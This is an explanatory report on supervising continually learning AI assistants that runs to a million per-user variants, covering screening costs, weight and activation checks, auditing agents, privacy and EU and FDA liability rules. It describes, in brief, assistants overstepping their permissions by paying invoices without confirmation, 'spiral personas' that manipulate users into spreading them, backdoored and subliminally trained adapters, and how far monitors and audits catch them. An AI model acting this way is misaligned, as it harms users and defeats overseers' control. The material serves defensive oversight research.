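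Some of the necessary tools exist for fixed models. Chan notes that activation probes, small programs that read a model's intermediate numbers, can detect harmful content about as well as separate language models can, and at a fraction of the cost. But the meaning of those numbers may shift as the weights change. A probe that worked in January could give wrong readings in June, so the provider would have to keep checking it against the model's behaviour. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative acknowledges that researchers lack mature methods for tracking a mechanism inside a model through repeated updates.

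Checking that refusal mechanisms are intact also wouldn't show what CodeBot had learned about attacks. And bad behaviour may develop through a different mechanism. Misalignment returned this way during longer training, despite penalties on the features researchers had chosen to protect. Internal checks could reasonably replace some of the frequent tests for gradual loss of refusals, but a provider would still need behavioural tests for new skills.

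For systems that learn through stored memory, the equivalent check is easier, because a program can read the notes a model is about to use. Al-Tawaha and colleagues built a monitor that compares those notes with the request before the model answers. For example, it checks for records about someone other than the person in the question. It caught 97.0% and 98.4% of memory-related failures in two sets of tests. When the monitor flags notes, the system can remove them, answer without memory or send the request for further checks. If the monitor often flagged harmless notes too, the assistant would lose much of the benefit of memory.

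## Monitoring many copies that have learned different things

If a million users each have their own variant of a model, the provider has a million systems to supervise, each of which has learned from a different person. Suppose an accountant tells her assistant to stop asking for confirmation before it renames files, and a month later it pays an invoice without asking. The provider would like to find that variant before it makes the payment, without fully testing every variant or reading everyone's conversations.

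### Testing, sampling and screening a million variants

In the illustrative service with one million users, the provider needs about 2,300 prompts to notice that one variant's rate of harmful answers has doubled from 1% to 2%. If an answer is 1,000 tokens long and tokens cost $10 per million:

- one variant: 2,300 × 1,000 × $10 ÷ 1,000,000 = $23
- one million variants: $23 million

A monthly round would therefore cost $23 per user, compared with about $3 for running and training the variant. The shorter answers and cheaper model from the earlier example would reduce this to 23 cents per variant, or $230,000 per round, not including scoring.

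The results would also be hard to use. With a 5% false-alarm rate, each round would wrongly flag about 50,000 unchanged variants and miss a fifth of those whose rate had doubled.

The provider could instead test a random sample. Suppose it tests 3,000 variants thoroughly and finds nothing wrong. If a share p of all variants is bad, the chance of this result is (1 − p)^3,000, which falls to 5% when p is about 0.001. So at 95% confidence, as many as 1 in 1,000 variants could still be bad, or 1,000 in the whole service. If only 100 are bad, a sample of 3,000 has just a 26% chance of including any of them. Sampling can show that a fault is rare, but it is unlikely to find a particular bad variant, such as the accountant's assistant.

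A quick screen of every variant does better. Suppose 100 variants in the million are bad, and the screen catches 99% of bad variants but also flags 1% of good ones:

- bad variants flagged: 100 × 0.99 = 99
- good variants flagged: 999,900 × 0.01 ≈ 9,999
- total: about 10,100

Only about one flagged variant in 100 is bad, even though the screen seems very accurate. If the provider suspended every flagged variant, nearly 10,000 people would needlessly lose their assistants. But the screen has reduced the search from a million variants to 10,100, which the provider can test for $232,000.

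### A scheme in layers

The provider first needs a register of its variants. Each entry would list the variant's base model, whether it began as a copy of another variant, what tools it can use and what kind of work it does. For every update, the provider would add the date, the training method, the results of the checks, the location of the previous checkpoint, and reference numbers for the conversations and notes that the variant learned from. The law may already require some of these records. At 2 kilobytes per update, a million updates a night would take up 730 GB a year, less than 1% of the space the adapters need.

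Next, an automatic check that takes little compute compares every variant with the base model. The provider can then group variants that have similar results, use similar tools and do similar work, and test a few from each group. If ten randomly chosen variants from a group all pass, up to 26% of the group could still be faulty, at 95% confidence. These tests can find common faults, such as one that affects most accountants' assistants, but they can miss rarer ones.

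Grouping also makes unusual variants easier to recognise. For example, willingness to discuss lethal doses is normal for a pharmacy's assistant but would stand out in a group of assistants that plan dinners. The provider would run deeper tests on variants that differ from their group. It would also run them on all variants in high-risk uses, whatever the basic check shows. High-risk uses might include moving money, advising on medicines and talking to children.

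Staff would then review the failed tests. They could withdraw the accountant's assistant's permission to make payments and leave everything else running. If the fault affected its answers more widely, they could return it to the last checkpoint that passed, or suspend it until they found the cause.

| Layer | Variants a month | Illustrative cost |
|---|---|---|
| Quick comparison with the base model | 1,000,000 | $115,000 |
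| Test of ten variants from each of 500 groups | 5,000 | $115,000 |
| Test of variants that the quick comparison flags | 10,100 | $232,000 |
| Test of variants in high-risk uses | 20,000 | $460,000 |
| Human review of failed tests | 1,830 | $92,000 |

The total is about $1 million a month, or $1 per user, assuming the quick comparison uses 115 prompts of 100 tokens each and a review takes half an hour and costs $50. If the rate of harmful answers has doubled in each bad variant, the scheme would find about 79 of the 100. The other 1,750 reviews would be false alarms.

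These tests still cover only one behaviour. Testing for ten would cost about $8 million a month, so the provider would have to choose tests based on what each assistant is used for. For example, an assistant that can't make payments doesn't need a test for careless payments.

### Comparing a variant with its base model

The scheme depends on the check that takes little compute. All the variants start from the same base model, so the provider can look for differences in their weights, in the numbers they compute as they read, or in their answers.

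Comparing weights takes the least computation because a program can examine an adapter without running the model. In *Spectral Geometry of LoRA Adapters Encodes Training Objective and Predicts Harmful Compliance*, Paul (2026) made 38 adapters for a model with 3 billion weights, some through ordinary training and others through training that rewarded harmful or unhelpful answers. A simple classifier told the two groups apart without a mistake, but the final test included only 11 adapters.

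The classifier failed completely on adapters made by a different method. When Paul trained it on adapters from one method and tested it on adapters from the other, it rated every adapter from the unfamiliar method as healthier than every altered adapter from the familiar one, even though models with the unfamiliar adapters could no longer write coherent text. A provider could avoid this problem by updating all its variants the same way, but it would need a new classifier whenever it changed its training method.

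Other researchers look for particular kinds of harm in the weights. *Weight space Detection of Backdoors in LoRA Adapters* (2026) reports that adapters trained to misbehave after a hidden cue concentrate their changes in fewer directions than harmless adapters do. *Detecting CSAM Text-to-Image LoRAs From Weights* (2026) describes a detector for image-generator adapters that people might use to produce child sexual abuse material. The detector was trained only on harmless adapters, including some that differed in the age of the people shown, so no illegal images were needed. A provider might use the same approach to look for variants that have learned about dangerous pathogens, although nobody seems to have tried this with language models.

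Reading a model's activations, the intermediate numbers it computes, takes a little more work. In *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*, Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026) built a check for the wider misbehaviour that can follow narrow training, such as training on risky financial advice. They chose seven traits, including honesty, harmlessness and sycophancy, and found a direction for each in the original model's activations, much as one would find a persona vector. During fine-tuning, they regularly had the model read 115 neutral prompts, without answering them, and measured how far its activations had moved in each direction.

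A small statistical program then used the seven measurements to predict how often the model would give misaligned answers, and raised an alarm if the prediction exceeded 6%. The researchers tested the program on four models with 7 to 9 billion weights, with training data they hadn't used to set it up. It missed 4 of 217 dangerous checkpoints and raised false alarms on 5 of 251 safe ones. All five false alarms came from training runs that later became dangerous.

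The direction of the change mattered. A program that measured only how far the activations had moved missed 24% of the dangerous checkpoints. In another experiment, Nghiem and colleagues trained models on either dangerous or harmless answers to the same questions about extreme sports. For one model, the harmless answers moved the activations 72% as far as the dangerous ones did. A provider that measured only distance could therefore mistake a variant that had learned a lot of harmless material for a dangerous one.

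These results are good enough for a first screen, though a 2% false-alarm rate would still flag 20,000 of every million healthy variants. On a larger Qwen model, the check missed every dangerous checkpoint before recalibration and 16.4% afterward. It also failed on models that were already misaligned when fine-tuning began. A provider would therefore need to recalibrate the check for each new base model and confirm that the model was aligned before users began teaching it.

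Activations can also show what a model has learned. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, ran the original and fine-tuned versions of a model on random web text and subtracted one set of activations from the other. They translated the average difference into related words. Adding this difference to the fine-tuned model's activations as it wrote made its answers resemble its fine-tuning data. For a model trained on false facts about baking, the words included "culinary", and adding the difference made the model bring recipes into unrelated answers.

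The researchers gave this evidence to an AI agent, which could also send five prompts to both versions of the model. Without seeing the training data, the agent worked out the general purpose of the training for 30 of 33 models (91%). An agent with neither the evidence nor the training data did so for only 39%, even with 50 prompts.

The traces were strong because the training was narrow. They became much weaker when Minder and colleagues added a tenth as much ordinary web text to the training data, and broad training of the kind that produces a chatbot left almost none. The traces should therefore be clear in a variant trained for weeks on a single subject, but they may be faint in one that has learned from a year of someone's emails, recipes and tax questions. Adding safety examples so that a variant keeps refusing harmful requests might also weaken the traces.

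The third kind of comparison uses the model's output. In *Continual Learning for Sequential Personalization of Small Language Models*, Paula, Kupssinskü and Barros (2026) trained an adapter in turn on classifying central bank statements, answering science questions and doing arithmetic. They did this for three models with at most a billion weights, small enough for a laptop. After each task, they gave the model a fixed set of questions and calculated the KL divergence between its next-token probabilities and those of the original model.

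Models that had drifted further tended to be less accurate. The correlation over 18 checkpoints was −0.683, where −1 is a perfect inverse relationship. It was −0.847 with the tasks in their original order but only −0.286 with the order reversed, and the weaker correlation could easily be chance. Similar amounts of drift could also reduce accuracy by different amounts. After the arithmetic training, Qwen's drift rose from 0.37 to 3.27 nats and its average accuracy fell from 61.0% to 59.1%. Llama's drift rose from 0.66 to 3.80 nats, and its accuracy fell from 57.8% to 48.5%.

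Paula and colleagues therefore say the measure isn't ready for setting the thresholds at which a provider should intervene. That caution seems right for a service where each user teaches an assistant different things in a different order. The provider could still use drift to decide which variants to test first among those with the same base model and kind of work.

### Automated audits

An AI agent can also do some of the deeper testing. In *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents*, Egler, Schulman and Carlini (2025) gave Claude Sonnet 4 access to a fine-tuned model, the original model and the training data. The agent could read training examples, question both models, run a set of harmful requests and write programs. It then gave the fine-tuned model a risk score from 0 to 10.

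The researchers tested the agent on eight models that somebody could have trained for misuse and five trained on harmless data, auditing each model 20 times. With all its tools, the agent detected 56.2% of the harmful models at a false-alarm rate of 1%. That rate is uncertain because it is based on one false alarm in 100 audits of only five harmless models. Some high scores for harmless models were also partly justified. One model, trained on Kashmiri text, occasionally failed to refuse harmful requests.

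Access to the training data helped the agent a lot in detecting harmful models. For example, the agent could find an unusual instruction in the training examples, repeat it to the model and see whether the model then answered harmful questions. Sending harmful requests without such an instruction detected only 19.4% of the harmful models.

An audit with a simpler set of tools cost about $1, but detected only 20.3% at the same false-alarm rate. Combining ten of these audits raised detection to 50.7% and cost roughly ten times as much. A single $1 audit cost less than 1% of what the researchers paid on average to fine-tune a model, but as much as about 17 nightly updates of a personal adapter.

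The provider could use the full audit instead of the $23 test on the 10,100 variants its screen had flagged. If the rates held and the two checks made unrelated mistakes, the audit would send human reviewers about 56 bad variants and 100 good ones, compared with 79 bad and 500 good from the $23 test. The audit would save reviewers a lot of time, but more bad variants would remain in service.

The method might do worse on personal variants, because Egler and colleagues mostly studied deliberate attacks. They say small, unintended losses of safety remain a challenge for it, and ordinary users would probably cause losses of that kind.

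### The same change in many variants

Testing variants one by one can miss a small change that affects all of them. If the rate of harmful answers rises from 1% to 1.1% in every variant, a 2,300-prompt test of any one variant will show nothing unusual. But if a million users each make one risky request a month, they will receive 1,000 more harmful answers each month.

Users could cause such a change just by asking for similar things. *The Memory Trap* (2026) reports experiments in which users asked agents to skip confirmation during minor programming chores. The researchers compared the agents' later behaviour with and without their notes or transcripts of these conversations. Agents often applied harmless lessons in situations where they didn't fit. In other experiments, agents invented flaws in sound arguments when they remembered that the user had suffered from uncritical feedback. Many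 people find confirmation requests annoying, so thousands of assistants might independently become too willing to act without asking.

The provider can cheaply detect a change shared by many variants by pooling their answers. It could send one risky prompt to each of 163,000 randomly chosen variants and compare their combined rate of harmful answers with that of the released model. That is enough to detect a rise from 1% to 1.1%, and the variants' answers would cost about $1,630. The result wouldn't identify the worst variants, but a rise would give the provider reason to look for a common cause, such as a new reward or a fault in the update program.

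### Faults that spread from one variant to another

Variants can also pick up faults from each other. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* cites Adele Lopez's description of "spiral personas", chatbot characters that persuaded users to post text online that would call up the same character in other chats. People had to carry the text between chats, but that step would be unnecessary if agents shared a memory store or weight updates.

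The essay also repeats Alex Mallen's argument that some values are especially likely to spread. An AI that wants long-term influence has a reason to pass that desire on to later copies. This is a serious concern for very capable agents, but a fault can also spread without that motive. For example, one accountant's assistant might save "no need to confirm payments" in an office's shared notes, and every other assistant in the office would read it the next morning.

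Variants could also pass on traits through training data that seems unrelated to them. Cloud and colleagues reported this effect, which researchers call subliminal learning. In the usual experiment, a "teacher" model is told to love a certain animal and then writes lists of numbers. A "student" with the same base model trains on the numbers alone and may start to prefer that animal too. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) investigates when this happens.

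The effect was strongest in adapters of medium rank and disappeared when the researchers trained all the weights. It also depended on the system prompt. At rank 32, a Qwen student mentioned wolves in 50.4% of its answers about animals with the system prompt used in training, but in 12.9% without it. The rate before training was 8.9%. Nief and colleagues call subliminal learning a fragile effect and an unstable way to transmit behaviour.

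This is less reassuring for a service with personal adapters, because its variants would all be adapters and would normally share a base model and perhaps a system prompt. When the system prompt named ChatGPT in both training and testing, a rank-16 student mentioned wolves 97.7% of the time. However, each teacher in these experiments had a single exaggerated preference and supplied 10,000 examples. Preferences for some animals didn't transfer, and the researchers found no effect in Llama 3.1.

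A pharmacy chain might run this risk if it asked the provider to train a new branch's variant on an existing branch's answers. Reading the training data wouldn't help much, and Egler and colleagues' auditing agent detected subliminal learning least often of the attacks they tested. Comparing activations looks more promising, because Minder and colleagues' agent identified a preference for cats in a model trained only on numbers, though they tested just one model of this kind.

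If the register records which variants read the same notes and which learned from another variant's answers, staff who find a fault in one variant can check the others it could have affected, however it spread. Without those records, they would have to screen every variant in the service again.

### Incidents with no obvious cause

Suppose the accountant complains about the invoice. The mistake might have come from a weight update, a saved note, a new system prompt or a random choice between two likely actions. Engineers can narrow down the cause by repeating the request without the notes, then with the old system prompt, then with the base model alone.

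If the cause seems to be an update, engineers can search for it among the saved checkpoints. With 30 nightly versions, they test the middle one to find which half of the month the fault first appeared in, then do the same within that half. About five such tests identify the night. If the fault appears in 1% of answers, they need about 300 attempts on each version they test for a 95% chance of seeing it, or about 1,500 in all. At 1,000 tokens per attempt and $10 per million tokens, that costs $15.

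The search works only if the fault appeared on a particular night and then remained. If the assistant became slightly less cautious every night for a month, no single update caused the fault. The accountant may also have deleted the conversations that led to it. In either case, the provider can restore a version of the variant from before the fault began, but it may never find out which lesson was wrong.

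### Monitoring and privacy

Providers can do much of this monitoring without reading any conversations. The weight check examines the adapter, and the activation check uses the provider's own prompts. An auditing agent is more intrusive because it works best when it can read the user's training examples.

Even checks that need little compute can reveal private information. Minder and colleagues' method is useful because it recovers the subject of the training data, and it can make a model write text that resembles that data. If someone has spent months discussing an illness with an assistant, the method might reveal it. Grouping variants by subject could also produce a list of people whose assistants have learned about depression or debt. A provider should therefore protect an adapter as carefully as the conversations it was trained on.

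False alarms make the problem worse. If staff read the conversations of every user whose variant the screen flagged, they would read about 10,100 people's conversations each month to find 99 bad variants. If the false alarms fell on users at random each month, staff would read the conversations of about 11% of users within a year.

The layers let the provider delay this intrusion. Programs would run the early checks and keep only the scores. Reviewers would begin with the variant's answers to test questions, which usually contain little about the user. They would ask the user to let them read conversations only if they couldn't explain a failed test any other way. If the user refused, the provider could roll the variant back or withdraw one of its risky permissions without reading the conversations.

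A law firm might not accept even that. It could run the provider's tests itself and send back the scores, along with the register entries that don't identify its clients. The provider would learn less when something went wrong, and it would have to trust the firm to run the tests properly.

### Variants on users' own devices

The strongest protection for privacy is to keep the variant on the user's phone or laptop. Google's phone keyboard, Gboard, is the best-known precedent. It had more than a billion installations by 2018, and Google used federated learning to improve its suggestions. In this method, each participating phone trains a copy of a shared model on what its owner types. The phone sends back only the changes to the model, and a server combines them:

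new shared model = old shared model + average of the phones' changes

*Applied Federated Learning* (2018) describes how Google trained, evaluated and released a model for search suggestions in this way without direct access to what people typed. *Federated Learning Of Out-Of-Vocabulary Words* (2019) describes another project, in which the keyboard learned words missing from its vocabulary. The paper says the server needed the phones' changes only briefly, but warns that a model may still memorise private text.

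The changes can also reveal what people typed. In *Two Models are Better than One*, Suliman and Leith (2022) attacked the federated training of Gboard's next-word prediction model. They recovered the typed words with high accuracy and could often reconstruct the original sentences. Adding random noise on the phone didn't prevent this. So a provider can't assume that an adapter is safe to collect just because the conversations stayed on the device.

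Gboard also had an easier task. Its phones helped train one shared model, which Google could test before sending it out. With personal variants, there would be no shared model to test, so each phone would have to test its own variant and report the results.

Part of Google's method would still be useful. *Towards Federated Learning at Scale* (2019) describes a system that labels each measurement with its training task and round, so engineers can see when something changed. A phone with a personal variant could similarly run the 115 neutral prompts overnight and send back seven numbers, the date of the last update and the version of the base model. This would reveal much less than sending an adapter with 84 million weights. If the provider needed only the average for all users, the phones could combine their results so that the provider never saw any user's results separately.

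| | Variant on the provider's servers | Variant on the user's device |
|---|---|---|
| Cheap checks | The provider runs them on every variant | The device runs them and reports the scores |
| Deeper tests | The provider can start them at any time | The user has to allow them and keep the device running |
| Human review | Staff can repeat the failed request | Staff depend on what the user sends |
| Rollback | Takes effect at once | Has to wait until the device is online, and the user may refuse |
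| Privacy | Depends on the provider's rules | Conversations stay on the device, but updates and scores can still reveal something |

Devices also limit what a variant can do, because a phone can't run the largest models. A small model that drafts messages and sorts photographs needs less supervision than a frontier model with access to a company's bank account. The difficult case is a small local variant that can use powerful online services. The provider of such a service could, for example, require recent test scores before letting the variant make payments, and leave the owner to supervise what the variant does offline.

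One possible compromise is to keep the variant on servers whose host can't read the data on them. Branwen's proposal for a personal model uses tamper-proof machines of this kind. A monitoring program could run on the same machine and send out only test scores and alarms. The provider could then use larger models and restore an old checkpoint immediately, but its staff would still need the user's help to investigate a failure.

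## Who is responsible for a model that has changed since release

Even careful monitoring will miss some bad variants, and people harmed by one will want to know who has to pay. In *When AI Models Can Continually Learn*, the law professor Wilf-Townsend (2025) imagines a case with three parties. A lab develops a general model and takes effective steps to stop it discriminating by race. A software firm retrains the model for the insurance industry. An insurance agent uses the firm's tool in her daily work and unintentionally changes it until it discriminates illegally against some of her clients.

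The user's ordinary corrections could change the tool in this way, though Wilf-Townsend doesn't say how the change happens. Suppose the tool suggests discounts and learns from whether the user accepts them. She often rejects discounts for clients in three postcodes because few people there buy a second policy. The tool then stops suggesting discounts in those postcodes, where most residents happen to be Black.

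### What each party could have known

The insurance agent would struggle to notice the change. Suppose the tool used to suggest a discount for 80% of clients of every race, and now does so for only 70% of her Black clients. The formula for comparing two rates gives the number of clients she would need from each group for an 80% chance of detecting the gap:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.8 × 0.2 + 0.7 × 0.3) ÷ (0.8 − 0.7)² ≈ 290

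If she sees 100 Black clients a year, that takes nearly three years. She would also have to record each client's race.

The software firm could test overnight whether her variant treats postcodes differently by giving it 300 pairs of invented applications that are identical except for the postcode. Even a gap of ten percentage points in the discount rate would mean about 30 fewer discounts for the affected postcodes. The firm would then have to check whether past insurance claims justified the difference.

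The lab knows least about this agency and may never see its data. But it probably knows more than the others about how easily further training weakens the model's safeguards, and could warn the software firm.

Wilf-Townsend gives arguments for holding either the insurance agent or the software firm liable, and leaves the question open. He writes that labs are an ideal target for regulation today because they have both the expertise and the control. When a model learns in use, its users gain some of that control over how it develops, but they rarely have the expertise to test it.

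In this version of the case, the software firm should bear most of the cost, because it chose to train the tool on the insurance agent's rejections and could have run the paired test. The same argument would apply to the lab if it hosted the tool and ran the updates itself. Otherwise, the lab should share the cost only if it misled the firm, for example by claiming that its safeguards would survive retraining. The insurance agent should pay if she ignored a failed test or deliberately taught the tool to discriminate.

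Wilf-Townsend also sees a strong argument for holding people responsible for changes they make deliberately, but he points out that these people may be hard to identify or unable to pay. One solution would be to let the client claim compensation from the software firm, which could then try to recover the money from the insurance agent.

The firm would need evidence of what she had taught the tool. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative warns that harm could come from the original training, later learning or both together, while liability rules assume that someone can identify a decision behind the harm. It suggests requiring detailed logs of what a system learns in use, which a register of variants and their updates could provide.

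### When a changed system counts as new in the EU

The European Union's AI Act places its strictest duties on high-risk AI systems, which include systems for pricing life and health insurance but not car insurance. Most of these duties fall on the "provider", the company that puts the system on the market, which in the insurance case is the software firm. Before selling the tool, the firm must carry out a conformity assessment, a documented check that the tool meets the Act's requirements.

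Article 3(23) of the EU AI Act defines a substantial modification as a change after release that the provider did not foresee or plan in the initial conformity assessment, and that affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose. A system changed in this way counts as new and needs another assessment.

The boundary is unclear in practice. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a paper from a think tank whose members include Apple and Microsoft, describes a retailer that uses AI to rank job applicants. If the retailer also starts using the system to choose employees for promotion and adds video analysis, it has probably made a substantial modification. If it only retrains the system on the past year's applications, accuracy may shift slightly between demographic groups, and whether that counts is less certain. In June 2026, the European Commission was still preparing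 guidelines on where the boundary lies.

The European Commission's *Article 43* makes an exception, in paragraph 4, for systems that keep learning. Changes to these systems aren't substantial modifications if the provider determined them at the initial assessment and recorded them in the technical documentation. The European Commission's *Recital 128*, an explanatory passage of the Act, adds that the provider must also have assessed the changes at that time.

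This gives providers a lot of discretion. For most high-risk uses on the Act's list, including insurance, the provider carries out the assessment itself, without an outside body. The software firm could therefore write a broad description of future learning and approve it. CERRE points out that providers can choose strategically how widely to define the first assessment. Learning that went beyond that assessment could still count as a substantial modification.

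The discriminating tool would probably exceed any lawful limits, which raises the question of who modified it. Under Article 25, a third party who makes a substantial modification to a high-risk system becomes its provider. The better reading is that the software firm made the change, since it designed the update process. Read literally, though, the article might make the insurance agent the provider because she rejected some discounts. CERRE finds a similar gap with AI agents that start doing high-risk work on their own, because the Act's rule on changes of purpose was written on the assumption that somebody chose the new use.

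If the insurance agent did become the provider, the amendments in the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) would require the software firm to supply technical documentation, tell her about known weaknesses and give her access for testing. She would still lack the skills to use much of this help.

Article 15(4) fits the case better. It requires developers of high-risk systems that keep learning to reduce, as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs will influence later inputs. The insurance tool could easily create such a feedback loop. Fewer discounts in the three postcodes would mean fewer sales there, and the tool could learn from those poor sales that discounts there were pointless.

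Checking for racial bias may require data about race, which European privacy law protects. The amendments let both providers and users of high-risk systems process such data when strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. Both must first establish that invented or anonymised data wouldn't work, and they may not pass the sensitive data to anyone else. The insurance agent therefore couldn't simply send her clients' records to the software firm. Paired tests with invented applications avoid this problem because they don't use real clients' data.

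### Which of these rules apply now

The amendments postponed the main duties for high-risk systems but did not change the definition of a substantial modification or the exception for planned learning.

| Rule | Effect on a system that learns | When it applies |
|---|---|---|
| Article 3(23) | Defines a substantial modification | Now, but it has little effect until the high-risk duties begin |
| Article 15(4) | Requires developers to limit biased feedback loops | 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as insurance; 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products |
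| Article 25 | Makes whoever substantially modifies a system its provider | The same dates |
| Article 43(4) | Exempts planned learning from a new assessment | Not postponed by name, but the requirements it refers to are |
| Rules for general-purpose models | Make some companies that modify a model its new provider | Since 2 August 2025; the Commission can enforce them since 2 August 2026 |

Systems that go on sale before December 2027 are also exempt from the high-risk duties unless their design changes significantly after that date. If the software firm starts selling its tool before then, it could argue that nightly learning was part of the original design and so doesn't change it. Regulators might disagree, but until they decide, firms have a reason to release learning systems early. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case.

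### The compute threshold for general-purpose models

Separate rules cover general-purpose models, such as the one the lab supplied. When another company modifies such a model, the Commission considers whether the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk, according to its guidelines as quoted by PYMNTS. The Act uses "systemic risk" to mean possible large-scale harm from the most capable models.

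According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a company that modifies a model becomes the provider of the modified model only if it uses more than a third of the computing power that went into training the original. Its duties then cover only the modification. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* gives the threshold as a third of 10²³ calculations for general-purpose models and a third of 10²⁵ for those with systemic risk.

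Learning from one user would never come close. Training takes roughly six calculations per weight for each token. For a model with 70 billion weights and a user who supplies 20,000 tokens a day, one year of updates takes:

6 × 70 billion × 7.3 million ≈ 3.1 × 10¹⁸ calculations

The user would need about 11,000 years to reach even the lower figure. Yet Qi and colleagues removed most of GPT-3.5 Turbo's safeguards with ten examples. The threshold sensibly spares small businesses the duties of an AI lab, but it is almost useless for judging whether a variant is still safe.

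According to Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's summary of the guidelines, later training by or for the original provider belongs to the same model's lifecycle and never creates a new model. A lab that updated a shared model every night would therefore keep its existing duties and couldn't shed them by calling each update a new model, but it wouldn't have to start over with each update.

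### Advance permission for medical devices

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has a more developed way to approve changes in advance. A company that wants to sell a medical device containing AI can submit a predetermined change control plan with its application. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) recommends that the plan describe the intended changes, their likely impact, and the methods for developing, validating and introducing them. If the FDA accepts the plan, the company can make those changes without a new application for each one.

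Suppose a company sells software that detects fractures in X-rays and wants to retrain it whenever hospitals buy new scanners. Its plan might allow the release of a new version only if that version finds at least 95% of the fractures in 5,000 test images with known diagnoses. The company would also assess what could go wrong, such as a new version doing better on new scanners but worse on old ones.

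The company couldn't rely on a plan about scanners if it also wanted the software to look for tumours. *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025) explains that the guidance includes a flowchart for deciding when a change still needs a new application. The guidance also covers labelling and quality control.

This is stricter than the EU's exception for planned learning in insurance, because a regulator reviews the plan before the product goes on sale. The company must also choose its tests before it sees the results, so it can't switch to an easier test if an update performs badly.

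Ropes & Gray's *FDA Finalizes Guidance on Predetermined Change Control Plans* (2024) suggests that such plans may be particularly useful for devices that evolve over time. A plan can easily cover a new version of the fracture software every six months. If the software learned separately in each hospital, every hospital's copy would have to pass the test, and a small hospital might not have enough fractures to test its copy on local cases.

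### Whether the method would work for an assistant

The same kind of plan could work well for the insurance tool, but it becomes vague when applied to a general assistant.

| Part of the plan | Fracture software | Insurance tool | General assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planned changes | Learn to read images from new scanners | Learn an agency's forms and wording, but not whom to offer discounts | Learn whatever users teach, within a drift limit |
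| Validation | X-rays with known diagnoses | Paired applications and past quotes | Tests of refusals, honesty and other behaviour that can be measured |
| Likely harm | Missed fractures | Unfair prices or the wrong cover | Too varied to list completely |
| Change outside the plan | Looking for tumours | Deciding which claims to pay | Difficult to define |

A plan for the insurance tool could have prevented the discrimination by ruling out rejected discounts as training data. Nobody could write a similar plan for an assistant that helps one user with tax returns and another with poetry. CERRE notes that general-purpose systems usually have no initial conformity assessment, so they have no approved purpose to compare later changes against.

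A regulator could instead approve the update procedure, as a lab's safety reviewers might have to do if there were a million variants. This would be weaker than the FDA's method, because nobody would know in advance what changes the regulator was approving. It would work better if the assistant had to switch off learning, or move to a separate approved variant, for uses such as medicine and insurance.

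Approving each system separately can also miss problems between systems. In another of CERRE's examples, a hospital uses AI to estimate patients' risk before surgery, and a second system uses those estimates to decide when to alert nurses afterwards. An update makes the first system more accurate for elderly patients and stays within its approved plan. But the second system now receives estimates unlike those it was tested on, so it may get worse even though nobody has changed it. Two assistants that learn separately and exchange information could have the same problem every night.

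### Whether to regulate models, companies or variants

Lawmakers can attach duties to a model, to the company that makes it, or to each variant of the model. These approaches can overlap, and continual learning complicates each in a different way.

| Target | Possible duty | Main objection |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Test every model trained with more than a set amount of computing power | The tested model may differ from what people use |
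| Company | Maintain safe procedures for training, updates and incidents | Users may cause important changes after the company has finished its work |
| Variant | Test and certify each copy according to its use | There may be millions of copies, and inspecting them threatens privacy |

Wilf-Townsend cites the EU's AI Act and California's SB 53 as laws that use training compute to decide which models some of their rules cover. He argues that if models change through use, there will be at least as many models as users, which could be "the nail in the coffin" for this approach. That seems too strong. An insurance agent's corrections won't turn a small model into a frontier model, so compute can still help regulators decide which base models deserve the most attention, though they would need another way to identify variants that have become dangerous.

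Some commentators therefore prefer rules about companies' practices. Wilf-Townsend objects that rules about how a lab develops a model become less effective if users later change the model significantly. This is a serious problem when users run the weights on their own computers. It matters much less when the company hosts the variants, because the company still decides what they may learn from, tests the updates and can undo them. Wilf-Townsend expects that regulators may want to control how developers let their models change.

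Regulating individual variants would address the insurance case most directly, since only one agency's copy discriminates. But Wilf-Townsend warns that continuously monitoring each person's model could raise privacy concerns. Regulating variants would also put duties on users who don't know how to test a model. A sensible compromise would make the hosting company responsible for the update procedure and require separate approval only for variants in high-risk uses.

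The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative proposes continuous certification, in which regulators monitor a system's behaviour in real time instead of approving it once. Auditors would need continuing access to the system's weights, its updates and the data it learns from. The initiative also suggests requiring developers to separate the parts of a system that implement safety behaviour from the parts that learn. It concedes that none of these ideas is fully developed.

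Each agency's variant of the insurance tool could keep its certificate as long as it passed the paired test every night. If a variant failed, or the software firm stopped sending results, its certificate would lapse and the agency would go back to the last approved version. A regulator could occasionally test the tool on its own secret set of applications, because the tool might have adapted to the usual ones.

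The regulator wouldn't need to see any client's file for this. For a general assistant, too, the regulator could receive only scores and ask a court for permission to see more.

A certificate of this kind would not cover a variant that someone runs at home on openly available weights. The law would have to rely mainly on that person's liability for harm, which does little to protect a victim if the person can't pay.
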